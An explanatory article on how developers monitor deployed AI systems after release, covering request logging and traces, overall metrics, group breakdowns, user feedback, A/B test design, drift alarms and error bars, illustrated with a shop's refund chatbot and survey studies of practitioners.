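# How AI developers use overall metrics, group breakdowns and user feedback to understand deployed systems

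## What developers can observe once an AI system is in use

An AI system that does well in testing can behave differently once the public starts using it, so developers keep measuring it after release. They rely mainly on overall metrics, group breakdowns and user feedback. An overall metric is one number that summarises behaviour across all requests or users, such as the share of tasks completed. A group breakdown is the same metric calculated separately for different groups of users or requests, such as those in each language. User feedback is both what people deliberately report and what developers infer from how people act.

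Engineers track response times, error rates and outages in AI systems, as they long have in ordinary software. These measurements miss an important kind of AI failure. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and industry sources, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) point out that a system can stay online and return technically valid responses while the quality of those responses falls without setting off an alarm.

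### One request, step by step

A kitchen appliance shop might run a customer-service chatbot on its website. If a customer writes that the kettle she bought three weeks ago leaks and asks for her money back, the shop's log will contain her message, the time, a conversation number and probably the app version. The log will not show whether the kettle leaks or what she hopes to achieve. She might be just as happy with a new kettle, or only want to know the rules before she drives to a branch.

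Before a model processes the message, the chatbot's software adds text around it. Some of this is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the shop's developers wrote, such as being polite and passing any refund above 100 dollars to a human. The rest comes from a search component that copies in the best-matching passages from the shop's help pages, a step developers call retrieval. A careful team logs which version of the system prompt was live and which passages the search returned, but it has no record of relevant pages that the search missed. Naveed and colleagues explain that a team that keeps only the final answer cannot tell whether a poor answer came from missing text, irrelevant text, or the model's handling of good text.

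The model is a mathematical function, learned from data, that takes the assembled text and produces new text in small pieces called tokens. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for software logs, lists what to record about each call to the model in its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. The conventions require the type of operation and the provider's name, and recommend the number of input and output tokens, the reason the model stopped, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much the output varies. Separate fields record the name of the model requested and the name of the model that produced the response, such as "gpt-4" and the more exact "gpt-4-0613" in the published examples.

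Under the same conventions, messages, system instructions and tool definitions are recorded only if the team opts in, and the entries for messages include a warning that messages probably contain personal information. A team that follows the defaults can therefore learn that a call used 100 input tokens and 180 output tokens and ended normally, but not that the answer was wrong.

Sometimes the model's output is a request to use a tool, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. The chatbot's software carries out the request and passes the result back to the model. The team can log the tool's name, the details sent to it and what came back, but this log doesn't prove that the customer received the money. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, separates the transcript (the complete record of what the system wrote and did)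 from the outcome (the state of things afterwards). For example, a flight-booking agent can write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The guide sketches a test for a refund agent that covers both. The test uses the transcript to check that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than 100 and sent a confirmation. It uses the records to check that the ticket is marked resolved and the refund processed.

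After the reply appears, the customer may give explicit feedback, which is a deliberate judgement such as a thumbs-down, a rating or a complaint. Or she may just rephrase her question, which developers count as implicit feedback, a judgement they infer from what a user does or says next. The chatbot's log ends when she closes the window, so if the reply told her to stop using the kettle, nobody at the shop knows whether she did.

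A shop can learn some of what happened after a customer's conversation with its chatbot by matching the conversation to payment records, or to a second complaint a week later. Someone has to build that link, and it only shows consequences that the shop has a record of. The developer of a chatbot that gives medical advice would have far fewer records to match.

The same shop might also run an older sort of model that scores each refund claim for likely fraud. The log contains only the input values and the score. The team finds out whether a claim was fraudulent weeks later, when an investigator closes the case, or never, if nobody investigates. In the meantime, the team can see the scores drift upwards. Naveed and colleagues caution that a shift in a model's predictions does not by itself prove that they have got worse.

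### The model and the deployed system

A deployed system consists of the model, prompts, retrieval, tools, serving infrastructure (the computers and software that run it) and the interface through which people use it. Customers only see these parts working together, so when they complain that "the AI" got something wrong, the fault may lie in an outdated help page that the system retrieved.

A case from Anthropic's guide shows that a model's score also depends on the test and the software around the model. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI system can reproduce published research results. A researcher then found faults in the test, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After the faults were fixed and the model was run with less restrictive software, the score rose to 95%. The test repairs and the new software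 both contributed to the gain, and the model itself did not change.

Naveed and colleagues divide a deployed system into five layers. In the shop's case, these are data preparation, the path from prepared input to output (including retrieval and the model), multi-step tool use, the serving infrastructure, and the business in which people act on the result. None of the 94 sources they reviewed covers monitoring in all five layers, and only eight cover four. Most attention goes to the path through the model, and the least to the infrastructure. This imbalance is a problem because a fault can start in one layer and become visible in another. A team that watches only the model's output may well blame the model for a bad reply that another layer caused.

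### Who sees which part

The shop pays the company that trained the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, for access through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The shop and the model's developer each see a different part of the same conversation.

The shop sees the customer's message, its own prompt, the search results, the thumbs-down and the order database. It cannot inspect the model's internals, the data behind the model or the machines that run it. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) warns that, with so little access, investigators cannot reliably attribute an incident to a leaked prompt or to a hidden failure of the model's alignment, meaning its training to behave as its makers intended.

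The company that trained the model receives the text of each request and knows what the model returned, but it sees little of the customer's product. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API. The researchers had no reliable way to link separate requests into one session. They could not tell whether anyone executed the financial trades Claude ordered, or whether a human reviewed an action afterwards. They believe that many of the apparent data thefts in the sample were security tests. In the shop's case, Anthropic could see Claude ask for a 40-dollar refund but would not know whether the request reached a bank or a developer's test account.

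A model maker can observe far more when it also owns the product. Anthropic can follow a whole session in Claude Code, its own programming agent, including the moments when users interrupt. This view is narrow, however, because Claude Code is a single product and people use it overwhelmingly for software engineering. A model maker learns about other companies' products mostly through what its customers choose to monitor and pass on. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards institute, records this gap.

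A developer may also process a conversation without keeping it. By default, OpenAI stores logs for detecting abuse, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, but approved business customers can have their content excluded. Under zero data retention, the strictest arrangement, the company keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the existing safety checks examine each interaction individually, while some serious risks only become visible across several. The company's remedy is an automated check that runs across related interactions and gives its staff only the category and severity of an alert.

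According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic required business customers who wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of data retention. It later announced an opt-in alternative in which the logs stay in the customer's own cloud account. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes a phased rollout, with broad availability planned for autumn 2026. Anthropic notes that such terms apply even when a customer buys the model through another company's cloud. Two businesses with identical chatbots can therefore give their model developers quite different evidence just because their contracts differ.

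### Three sources of evidence and three ways to test

Suppose the shop's chatbot handles 10,000 conversations in a week, 8,750 in English and 1,250 in Polish. An overall metric shows that the chatbot does what the customer wanted in 82% of them. A group breakdown shows that the rate is 85% in English but 61% in Polish, a gap hidden by the overall figure. Developers call a subset of requests that share a feature, such as language or software version, a slice. User feedback can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. For example, several customers complain that the chatbot requires an order number, which people who paid in a branch don't have.

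Three methods help to produce or check evidence of this kind:

- An offline evaluation is a test run on a fixed set of inputs, outside live use. The shop could write 50 refund requests, run every new version of the chatbot on them and compare the results before any customer is affected. The danger, as Anthropic's guide puts it, is false confidence when the test inputs don't match what real users ask.
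- An A/B test assigns live users at random to two versions and compares their results. Because chance alone decides who gets which version, a difference larger than chance would produce points to the change itself. The method only covers changes that a team actually releases, and it can take days or weeks.
- An automated grader is a model instructed to label or score another model's outputs. It makes it possible to judge thousands of conversations that no staff could read, though it makes mistakes of its own, so teams check it against human judgements.

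Developers can also have an AI model classify usage data when privacy rules prevent people from reading it. In its study of agents, Anthropic had Claude classify the tool calls because its researchers could not inspect the underlying data by hand.

### Describing, predicting and explaining

The shop's 61% figure describes 1,250 past conversations, and it stays true whatever happens next.

If the manager concludes that Polish-speaking customers will fare about as badly next month, that is a prediction, and it assumes that next month's customers, questions and software will resemble last week's. A new model or a product recall could make the prediction wrong, but the 61% would still be just as accurate as a record of last week.

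An explanation is a claim about why the chatbot fails. For example, the search component may return English help pages in answer to Polish questions. Unlike the figure alone, this explanation gives the shop a prediction to test, which is that better search results should raise the success rate. The shop can change only the search component and check whether the rate rises, a test researchers call an ablation. This test would not settle the deeper question of why the model, given an English page and a Polish question, writes a bad answer instead of translating the page.

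A single study can describe how people use a system, predict how that use will change and suggest reasons for it. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns and more experienced users in around 9%. It expects the rate to level off eventually, and suggests that experienced users interrupt more because they stop approving every action in advance and instead watch the work and step in when needed. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may bring harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway, and that the product's default settings push newcomers towards approving each step. Interruption counts alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

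## Which kinds of evidence teams combine

Teams usually collect several kinds of evidence because a single count is rarely enough to explain why users behave as they do. Companies publish little about how they do this, so most of what outsiders know comes from interviews and surveys.

For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, between February and May 2025. The products included a tool that summarises medical conversations, an in-car voice assistant and a legal search system. Some participants worked in firms with fewer than five people, others in companies with more than 500. Most of them used another company's model through an API and built the rest of the system themselves. The researchers sorted what they heard into ten practices:

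| Purpose | Practice | Participants (of 19) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating the product | Collecting user feedback, before and after launch | 17 |
| | Consulting experts in the subject throughout development | 15 |
| | Running automated tests | 13 |
| | Making informal "vibe checks" | 12 |
| Designing the evaluation | Turning vague goals into things a team can check | 14 |
| | Choosing metrics | 14 |
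| | Turning one-off tests into reusable tools | 11 |
| Organising the work | Agreeing with colleagues on what to evaluate | 13 |
| | Arguing for time and money to evaluate | 10 |
| | Documenting methods for later projects | 6 |

In a vibe check, a developer tries the system and judges its answers by feel, usually before anyone has defined a metric. Vibe checks can be quite orderly. For example, the designer of a creative-writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, checked whether each answer sounded like a real person when spoken aloud, and entered a mark in a large spreadsheet, but she still described the result as based on vibes.

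### Why teams distrust benchmarks and thumbs

A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks for comparing models. Several participants looked at public rankings when choosing a model, but none reported running a full benchmark suite on their own product, and one called such suites "bordering on useless". Benchmarks mostly test a model on general tasks, while a product team needs to know whether its whole system, including its prompts and documents, works for its users. The participant who worked on medical summaries said that one wrong word can negate an entire clinical report, and a model's average score on exam questions does little to show whether it will make such errors.

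Six participants doubted the value of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, even though these come from real users. One of them, who worked on legal search, explained that an answer can go wrong in several specific ways, and a thumbs-down doesn't show which one occurred. Another participant's team added a menu of likely reasons for dissatisfaction.

Some teams watch people use the product instead. The in-car team asked users to think aloud and saw the assistant do something only roughly related to a request. The engineers considered this a bug, but the user was delighted and believed the assistant had done exactly what she or he wanted. A sincere thumbs-up from that user would have hidden the fault.

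Only three of the 19 participants actively used automated graders, for example to score answers for truthfulness. Another considered the method but rejected it as a black box.

### How other teams compare

Microsoft's developers had more infrastructure and used a wider mix. Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, interviewed 26 people there and emailed a survey to 12,878. They received 332 responses, and only 182 of those respondents went on to the questions about language models. In that group:

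- 58.1% had tried new kinds of usage metrics suited to language models;
- 50.6% had tried automated graders;
- 36.7% had tried A/B tests;
- 29.6% had tried running offline evaluations on an automatic schedule.

Almost all the interviewed teams tracked whether users saw a feature, tried it and kept what it produced. Some also counted how often the model apologised. Every team released new features to a small group first, a method called a canary release, and several used the early comments to decide what to fix.

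Microsoft's privacy rules barred developers from reading commercial customers' conversations, so a few teams had an automated grader assess the conversations and report only on their quality. About a quarter of survey respondents had tried this.

Van der Maden and colleagues misreport two of the survey's numbers. They write that Microsoft teams spend 76.6% of their effort on manual testing and that only 36.3% have proper evaluation mechanisms. In the original survey, 76.6% of respondents reported manual effort as a challenge, but the survey gives no figure for how much effort they spent. The other number is nearly the opposite of what the later paper reports, since 36.3% of respondents said that evaluation was missing or inconsistent.

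For *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (2022), a study from before ChatGPT, Zhou, Daumé and colleagues interviewed 18 people who worked on natural language generation (software that writes text) and surveyed 61. Half of the survey respondents worked only in universities. Metrics based on real usage had the most support, with 89% calling them reliable, compared with 71% for inspecting texts by hand and 50% for automatic metrics. But only 30% regularly evaluated their systems with users in live settings, and among academics it was 12%. Many respondents had no live product. Of the 77% who regularly read through generated texts themselves, only 38% regularly followed a formal method.

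More recent surveys cover agents, systems in which a model carries out a task in several steps by calling tools. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) collected 306 survey responses, 86 of them about agents in live or pilot use, and studied 20 cases in depth. Human checking was the most common way to evaluate an agent, at 74%, followed by automated graders at 52% and fixed rules at 42%. Only 31 people answered this question, so the percentages are uncertain. Respondents could tick several methods, so 74% is the share that used human checking at all. The figure doesn't establish the abstract's claim that these teams relied on it most.

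The case studies give more detail on how teams combine the methods. All the teams with automated graders also had people review the results. In two cases, the grader gave each answer a confidence score, and the team sent experts the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the rest. The sample can catch mistakes in answers the grader scored with high confidence. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark set of their own and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. For some, quick automatic checks were hardly possible. For example, the mistakes of an AI agent used in insurance came to light only later, through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment.

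Teams that build programming agents have an advantage because they can run the code and see whether it works. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 such developers, 15 of them at large technology companies, between February and May 2026, and surveyed 80 more. They found that teams increasingly write their tests early and use them to steer development, instead of testing at the end. A team that does this risks treating its tests as the definition of good behaviour simply because they exist. Testing before release is also not enough, because an agent may plan or use its tools differently after the supplier updates the model, even if the team has changed nothing.

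The questions and the groups studied differed from one study to the next, so the results shouldn't be read as a trend from 2022 to 2026. The studies all show that teams still use human judgement even when they have plenty of automated tests.

### The missing group breakdowns

Group breakdowns are not among the ten practices in the table, which suggests that they did not come up often or distinctly enough in the interviews to form a category. Their absence does not show how many of the 19 teams calculate them. The interviewers asked about evaluation in general, so a team that splits its test results by language might not have mentioned it, or the researchers might have counted it as automated testing. Practitioners elsewhere do design group breakdowns, and other researchers have studied 33 of them doing so.

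The surveys offer only indirect evidence of whether teams compare groups of users. At Microsoft, 39.7% of respondents said they had adopted some evaluation of bias and fairness, but Nahar and colleagues do not report how many compared groups of real users. In the 2022 survey by Zhou and colleagues, 20% of respondents systematically measured fairness and inclusion problems other than toxic language. More than a third considered fairness a separate research area from evaluating generated text, which may be one reason general accounts of evaluation omit it.

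Another reason is that many developers do not know who their users are. Participants in the US standards institute's workshops told Rao and colleagues that they lacked this information, although the stakes are different if the users are children or doctors. A team that has not recorded users' ages cannot compare age groups, but it can still compare languages or app versions, which are often already in the logs. The kettle shop could find the gap between its English and Polish conversations without learning anything else about its customers.

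### Results that lead nowhere

Seventeen of the 19 participants had evaluation results but could not work out what to change in response. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the results-actionability gap.

One participant worked for a company that makes case-management software. Its designers, product managers and engineers disagreed about what they were evaluating, so she called a meeting. They settled on groundedness, which is whether the documents the system retrieved support its answer. She said they chose it partly because it was the option people rejected least. She then asked what the company would do if the score was 0.5. The best answer she got was that they would monitor for trends, and nobody would say whether a bad score could lead them to withdraw the product.

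Another participant belonged to a tiny team that had built a chatbot to support training. A young Black woman who tried it found it patronizing. The developers had not noticed this, but they accepted that she was right about her own experience and that they needed to do something. They couldn't tell from her comment whether to change the tone set in the prompt, the chatbot's persona, the length of its answers or the order of the conversation.

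These two teams were stuck for different reasons. The chatbot's developers wanted to act but did not know which part to change. The software company had never decided what groundedness score would be unacceptable, so finding the cause of a 0.5 would not have settled whether that score was acceptable. Van der Maden and colleagues mainly emphasize how hard it is to find causes. A low score may come from the prompt, the search component, the model or the way they interact, and one participant described a fault caused by a combination of six things. But the software company's case suggests that some of the gap comes from teams failing to make decisions.

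Other teams had the same trouble. A participant at Rao and colleagues' workshops said it was unclear what the plan was once monitoring detected an anomaly. Some of the 19 gave up on diagnosis. The developer of an educational product sometimes found it easier to redo the whole thing. Another participant said that when problems turned up late, colleagues released the product anyway and promised to deal with them later.

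The researchers recommend three habits, which they drew from the more successful teams and from related work:

- Before building a component, write down how it is most likely to fail, how the team would notice and what it could then adjust.
- Keep a shared record of odd outputs, changes and their effects, so that the next project doesn't start from nothing.
- Change one thing at a time and measure the effect before changing the next.

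Nobody has tested whether teams that adopt these habits close the gap. The third habit is also harder to apply than it sounds. If a fault arises only when two components interact, changing either one alone may not reveal it. One participant described a model that worked "two times in five". With a system that erratic, a few good answers after a change may be luck, so the team has to repeat each test many times before it can conclude that the change helped.

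### Are vibe checks a stopgap?

Most participants hoped to move from informal checks to something more systematic, and some were embarrassed by their current methods, which one called "not at all scientific". Van der Maden and colleagues think this embarrassment is misplaced because informal checks are a necessary adaptation to language models. They argue that researchers should help teams improve these checks instead of trying to replace them.

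They give four reasons. Public benchmarks don't cover the particular setting where a general-purpose model has to work. The model's answers vary, and reasonable users disagree about which ones are good, so there is often no answer key. Familiar metrics such as accuracy don't track users' experience well in open-ended conversation. Busy teams don't think new evaluation tools are worth the time they take to learn.

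The researchers contrast this with earlier work, which they say treated manual checking as a burden or as a phase to get through until better metrics arrived. The contrast is less sharp in the earlier papers themselves. An interviewee in Zhou and colleagues' study used the phrase "in-between phase" when talking about the habit of using every automatic metric available. A Microsoft interviewee in Nahar and colleagues' study had already said that evaluation could not be fully automated because "it requires us to keep our brain on".

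Some of the four reasons are stronger than others. Users will still disagree however good the software gets, so somebody will always have to judge what counts as a good answer. But learning new tools could quickly become easier than it was in early 2025, when the interviews took place. The interviews show that people keep making vibe checks and find them useful. To show that the checks are necessary, researchers would have to compare teams that make them with similar teams that don't and see which miss more faults.

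The patronizing chatbot is also a good argument against relying on developers' instincts alone, because its developers had tried it and noticed nothing wrong. Zhou and colleagues had warned in 2022 that the people who build such systems may not resemble the people who use them.

Teams can use informal checks to find out what to measure. The developer of the educational product noted what he liked and disliked in the outputs, turned these reactions into a list of criteria and gave the list to an automated grader. He found the grader's examples of strong and weak passages more useful than its scores, and he made the final decision himself.

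### No agreed way to monitor

With so much depending on the product, it is not surprising that the field has no common method. Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33, 26 and 157 attendees, and reviewed 87 papers. They sorted monitoring into six categories:

- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended;
- operations, or whether the service runs steadily;
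- human factors, which covers how people interact with the system and the quality of what they get;
- security against attacks and misuse;
- compliance with laws and other rules;
- large-scale impacts on people and society.

Most of the evidence in this section falls under functionality and human factors. Human factors made up a larger share of workshop participants' comments than of the papers' content, which may mean that researchers are neglecting a problem practitioners often encounter.

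Participants complained that they had no standards to judge their monitoring against, and that it was often unclear what to measure. Some of this is hard to avoid, since a refund chatbot and a medical summariser need different metrics. But one participant said that teams calculated their metrics so differently that it was hard to build a shared monitoring platform. Even within one company, two teams that both report 82% success may therefore have counted success differently.

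Asking users more questions has its own difficulties, since participants expected people to ignore automatic pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy.

### The usual tool chain

Although teams choose different metrics, they tend to need the same five kinds of tool: request tracing, a test runner, an experiment platform, a dashboard and a feedback inbox. Different people often manage these tools. Suppose a customer of the kettle shop clicks thumbs-down and complains in Polish that the chatbot sent her an English help page.

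A user's complaint arrives in the feedback inbox, which collects ratings, comments and bug reports. Customer-service staff or a product manager probably read it first, but they can't tell from it what happened inside the system.

For that, an engineer opens the trace, the record of one request from start to finish. A trace consists of spans, one for each step, such as searching the help pages or calling the model. In this case, the trace would show whether the search component returned an English page. Arize Phoenix and Langfuse are open-source tools for collecting traces, and *Agent System Operations* (2026) counts Langfuse among the most active open-source projects of its kind. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) notes that such tools show precisely what an agent did in a given run but are much less help in predicting what will go wrong next.

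A manager would want to know whether many other customers had the same problem. The dashboard shows figures for all conversations over time, and perhaps for each language. Some Microsoft teams had a daily chart of the quality of real responses, as scored by an automated grader. But according to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), few organisations have a reliable way to assess the quality of live answers beyond error rates and response times. Dashboards can also break, and the people who read them may not be able to fix them. An engineer told Nahar and colleagues that her dashboard sometimes had no data for the past two weeks, and that she had to track down someone in another team to find out why.

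Dashboards are better at showing that something has changed than why. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) gives the example of an agent that passes every benchmark while its intended users abandon it. The monitoring tools record the falling use but don't connect it to their own quality scores or identify the kind of failure. Polish customers who stop using the chatbot, for example, might have given up on it or stopped buying kettles.

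Once the engineer has changed the search component, a test runner repeats the team's offline evaluation on the new version and reports which requests pass. DeepEval is one tool built mainly for this job. Engineers and data scientists may read the same report differently. One interviewee at Microsoft said that engineers often expected every test to pass, as with ordinary software, whereas someone trained in research could learn something useful about the system's limits from 63 failures. A team needs to decide which tests must always pass, such as a check that the system never refunds the same kettle twice, and which only measure how well the system performs.

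If the tests look good, the experiment platform runs an A/B test of the old and new versions. One Microsoft team split its users in half when it moved to a new model. Another checked during its A/B tests that the software was recording the right events, because a logging fault in one version could look like a difference in quality. At the shop, a data scientist would probably analyse the experiment, and a manager would decide whether to release the change to everyone.

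Combining this evidence depends on linked records. If the thumbs-down button does not save the conversation number, an engineer has a complaint about an English help page and thousands of traces from the same day, but no reliable way to tell which trace belongs to the complaint.

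## How overall metrics are calculated and what they can miss

Two teams can calculate different success rates from the same log. The calculation depends largely on whether anyone ever learns the correct answer. The kettle shop finds out whether its fraud model was right when an investigator closes a case, but for most chatbot conversations, no one ever establishes a correct answer.

### When a correct answer exists

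Suppose the shop receives 1,000 refund claims, 50 of them fraudulent. The model flags 60 claims, 40 of which are frauds, so it raises 20 false alarms and misses 10 frauds.

- Accuracy = correct decisions / all decisions = 970 / 1,000 = 97%
- Precision = frauds flagged / all claims flagged = 40 / 60 = 67%
- Recall = frauds flagged / all frauds = 40 / 50 = 80%
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73

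Accuracy is misleading here because fraud is rare, so a model that never flagged anything would score 95%. F1 avoids this problem by leaving out the honest claims that the model correctly let through, but it can still hide a real difference. A more cautious model might flag 38 claims, 32 of them frauds. Its F1 is also 0.73, although it misses eight more frauds and bothers 14 fewer honest customers. The shop's choice should depend on how much each kind of mistake costs, which F1 doesn't take into account.

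*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) sampled 200 research papers and found that most of the common metrics do not distinguish between types of error. Of the 195 papers that evaluated a model, only 26 included error bars.

### When there is no answer key

For a chatbot or a writing tool, teams mostly measure what users do with the output and how smoothly the service runs.

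| Metric | Usual formula | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Tasks completed / tasks started | Users may stop attempting hard tasks |
| Edit rate | Accepted outputs that users later change / accepted outputs | It falls if users stop checking |
| Text retention | Characters still there after a set time / characters accepted | Users may keep text that is wrong |
| User retention | Users who return in a set period / users who started | Some users have no alternative |
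| Error rate | Failed requests / all requests | A wrong answer counts as a success |
| Latency | Time from request to response | Shorter, worse answers arrive sooner |

The exact definition of a metric affects what it can miss. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant, suggests code while a developer types. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) describes metrics that count the suggestions each user accepts, dismisses or ignores, and the accepted characters that the user has not reverted after 30 seconds and after five minutes. Longer suggestions can raise the character count even if developers keep the same fraction of what they accept. The team caps each user's total at 35,000 characters, which limits the influence of very heavy users.

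A team must also choose between averaging over requests and averaging over users. Suppose one customer has 100 conversations with the shop's chatbot, 90 of them successful, and ten other customers have one conversation each, five of which are successful. The average success rate is 54% across customers but 86% across conversations, because 100 of the 110 conversations come from one customer.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) uses two averages to measure engagement with Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Engagement breadth is the share of days on which each user engaged, averaged over all users. Engagement depth is total engagement divided by the number of users who engaged at all. If a new model attracts people who chat only briefly, depth can fall even though nobody is chatting less than before.

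Average latency can hide the slowest responses. If 98 replies take one second and two take a minute, the average is 2.2 seconds, which no customer experienced. Teams therefore report percentiles or the share of slow requests. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026), a study of a tool that designs app screens, tracks the shares of tasks that finish within 60 seconds, within 100 seconds and after more than 180 seconds.

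### Late answers and drift

In fraud detection, it typically takes 30 to 180 days after a decision to learn whether there was fraud, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), and the company cannot calculate precision until then. Recall is harder to calculate because a company that investigates only flagged claims never finds the frauds the model missed. To estimate recall, it would also have to investigate a random sample of unflagged claims.

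While they wait, teams watch for drift, meaning changes over time. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the relationship between inputs and correct answers changes. Teams also watch for shifts in the model's predictions. Without correct answers, they can observe inputs and predictions but can't observe concept drift directly. If fraudsters learn to write claims that look honest, the inputs and predictions may both seem normal while recall falls sharply.

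In the simulation in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a classifier's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. The monitors that worked without correct answers gave no reliable warning; they raised occasional alerts, but they had done so before the decline too. An alarm based on precision went off soon after the decline began if correct answers arrived at once, and several steps later if they took a week. With delays of months or years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, it never went off during the simulation.

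Drift alarms also go off when nothing has changed. One popular measure, the population stability index (PSI), sorts old and new values into bins and adds up, over all bins:

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

A common rule is to raise an alarm when PSI reaches 0.2. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring without any drift. With 50 records a day, the PSI alarm went off on all 30 days, and with 200 a day it went off on 1.6 days on average. Small samples set off the alarm because random scatter alone produces an average PSI of roughly 0.18 with ten bins and 50 records. Singh also concludes that stricter thresholds greatly reduce false alarms from three other detectors, but the paper's detailed results show the same number with and without them.

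When samples are very large, a statistical test can detect trivial changes. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* cites a study of supply-chain models in which every drift test gave a highly significant result, but none of the results mattered in practice.

For language-model products, *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) recommends tracking reply length, similarity to a saved set of earlier replies, and later results such as sales. A change in these measures may have a cause outside the team's own product. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes more than four months of hourly checks on 189 access points through which companies offer models. The checks compared the probabilities each model gave to possible next tokens and found 37 suspected changes at 29 access points. Two of the providers contacted declined to give details.

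### How much a metric varies by chance

Even if nothing changes, next week's success rate will differ from this week's. The standard error measures the typical size of such chance differences. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for the standard error of a mean, and a simpler version for results that are either success or failure:

- Standard error = √(variance of the scores / n)
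- For a success rate p: standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The chatbot's 82% figure, based on 10,000 conversations, has a standard error of 0.38 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 81.2% to 82.8%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true long-run rate about 95% of the time. The interval matters only if the manager uses last week's figure to judge how the chatbot performs in general.

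The formula assumes that conversations are independent, but conversations with the same customer usually aren't. If a customer writes in an unusual dialect, or keeps asking about the same broken kettle, five of their conversations may fail for one reason. The shop learns less from those five failures than it would from failed conversations with five different customers.

If each customer has m conversations and the correlation between their results is r, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × r. Suppose 2,000 customers had five conversations each, with a correlation of 0.3. The factor is 2.2, so the 10,000 conversations carry as much information as about 4,500 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.38 to 0.57 points. A simple remedy is to calculate one average per customer and treat customers as the data points.

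Test questions can be related in the same way. Miller examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages and found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

Treating prompts from the same user as independent can change whether a result is statistically significant. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned users of Meta's chatbot to different models but analysed a million prompts per model as if each were independent. One model received 9.7% more heart reactions than the baseline, which was just significant at the usual 5% level. If the true standard error were only 8% larger than the calculated one, the result would not be significant. Another model's 28% increase is much more reliable, because the standard error would have to be about three times as large to make it non-significant.

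A language model's answers vary, which adds to the noise. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that code written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that the supplier had changed something without announcing it, but a single failure could just as well be ordinary variation.

In offline tests, a team can reduce this noise by asking each question many times and by comparing two models on the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates the effect for two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. The gap between them must be at least 11 points to be statistically significant without either technique, but 2 to 4 points can be enough with both. Live experiments usually can't compare two versions on the same questions, because each user sees only one version.

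### An A/B test, step by step

Suppose the shop wants to know whether a new system prompt makes its chatbot better.

1. The team chooses a primary metric before the test. Here it is the share of conversations that do what the customer wanted, which the team hopes to raise from 82% to 84%.
2. It chooses guardrail metrics, which must not get worse, such as response time and mistaken refunds.
3. It calculates how many conversations it needs. A common standard is a 5% two-sided test with 80% power. This means a 5% chance of finding a difference, in either direction, where none exists, and an 80% chance of finding the expected difference if it is real. The number for each version, or arm, is about 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)². For 82% and 84% this comes to about 5,500, or more if customers return.
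4. It assigns customers, not conversations, to the two arms, so that nobody switches back and forth. The design tool's developers did this by converting each user's ID into one of 1,000 buckets and assigning whole buckets to an arm. The team also checks that each arm received its intended share of users, because a mismatch suggests a fault in the assignment or the logging.
5. It runs the test for the planned time. Most of the Copilot experiments lasted at least a week, so that they covered weekdays and weekends.
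6. It looks at the size of the difference, its confidence interval and every guardrail.

Small improvements take large samples to detect, because halving the expected difference roughly quadruples the sample size given by the formula in step 3. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against running a test large enough to detect a gain too small to affect the decision.

*Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) shows that if the same users keep returning, running a test longer reduces the uncertainty only to a certain level above zero. To reduce it further, the team needs more users.

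The stopping rule in step 5 matters because results fluctuate. If a team checks ten times at even intervals and stops at the first significant result, its chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist rises from 5% to about 19%. Stopping early because users are being harmed doesn't create false successes. Gong and colleagues stopped four of their 24 experiments early, mostly because interim results were clearly bad.

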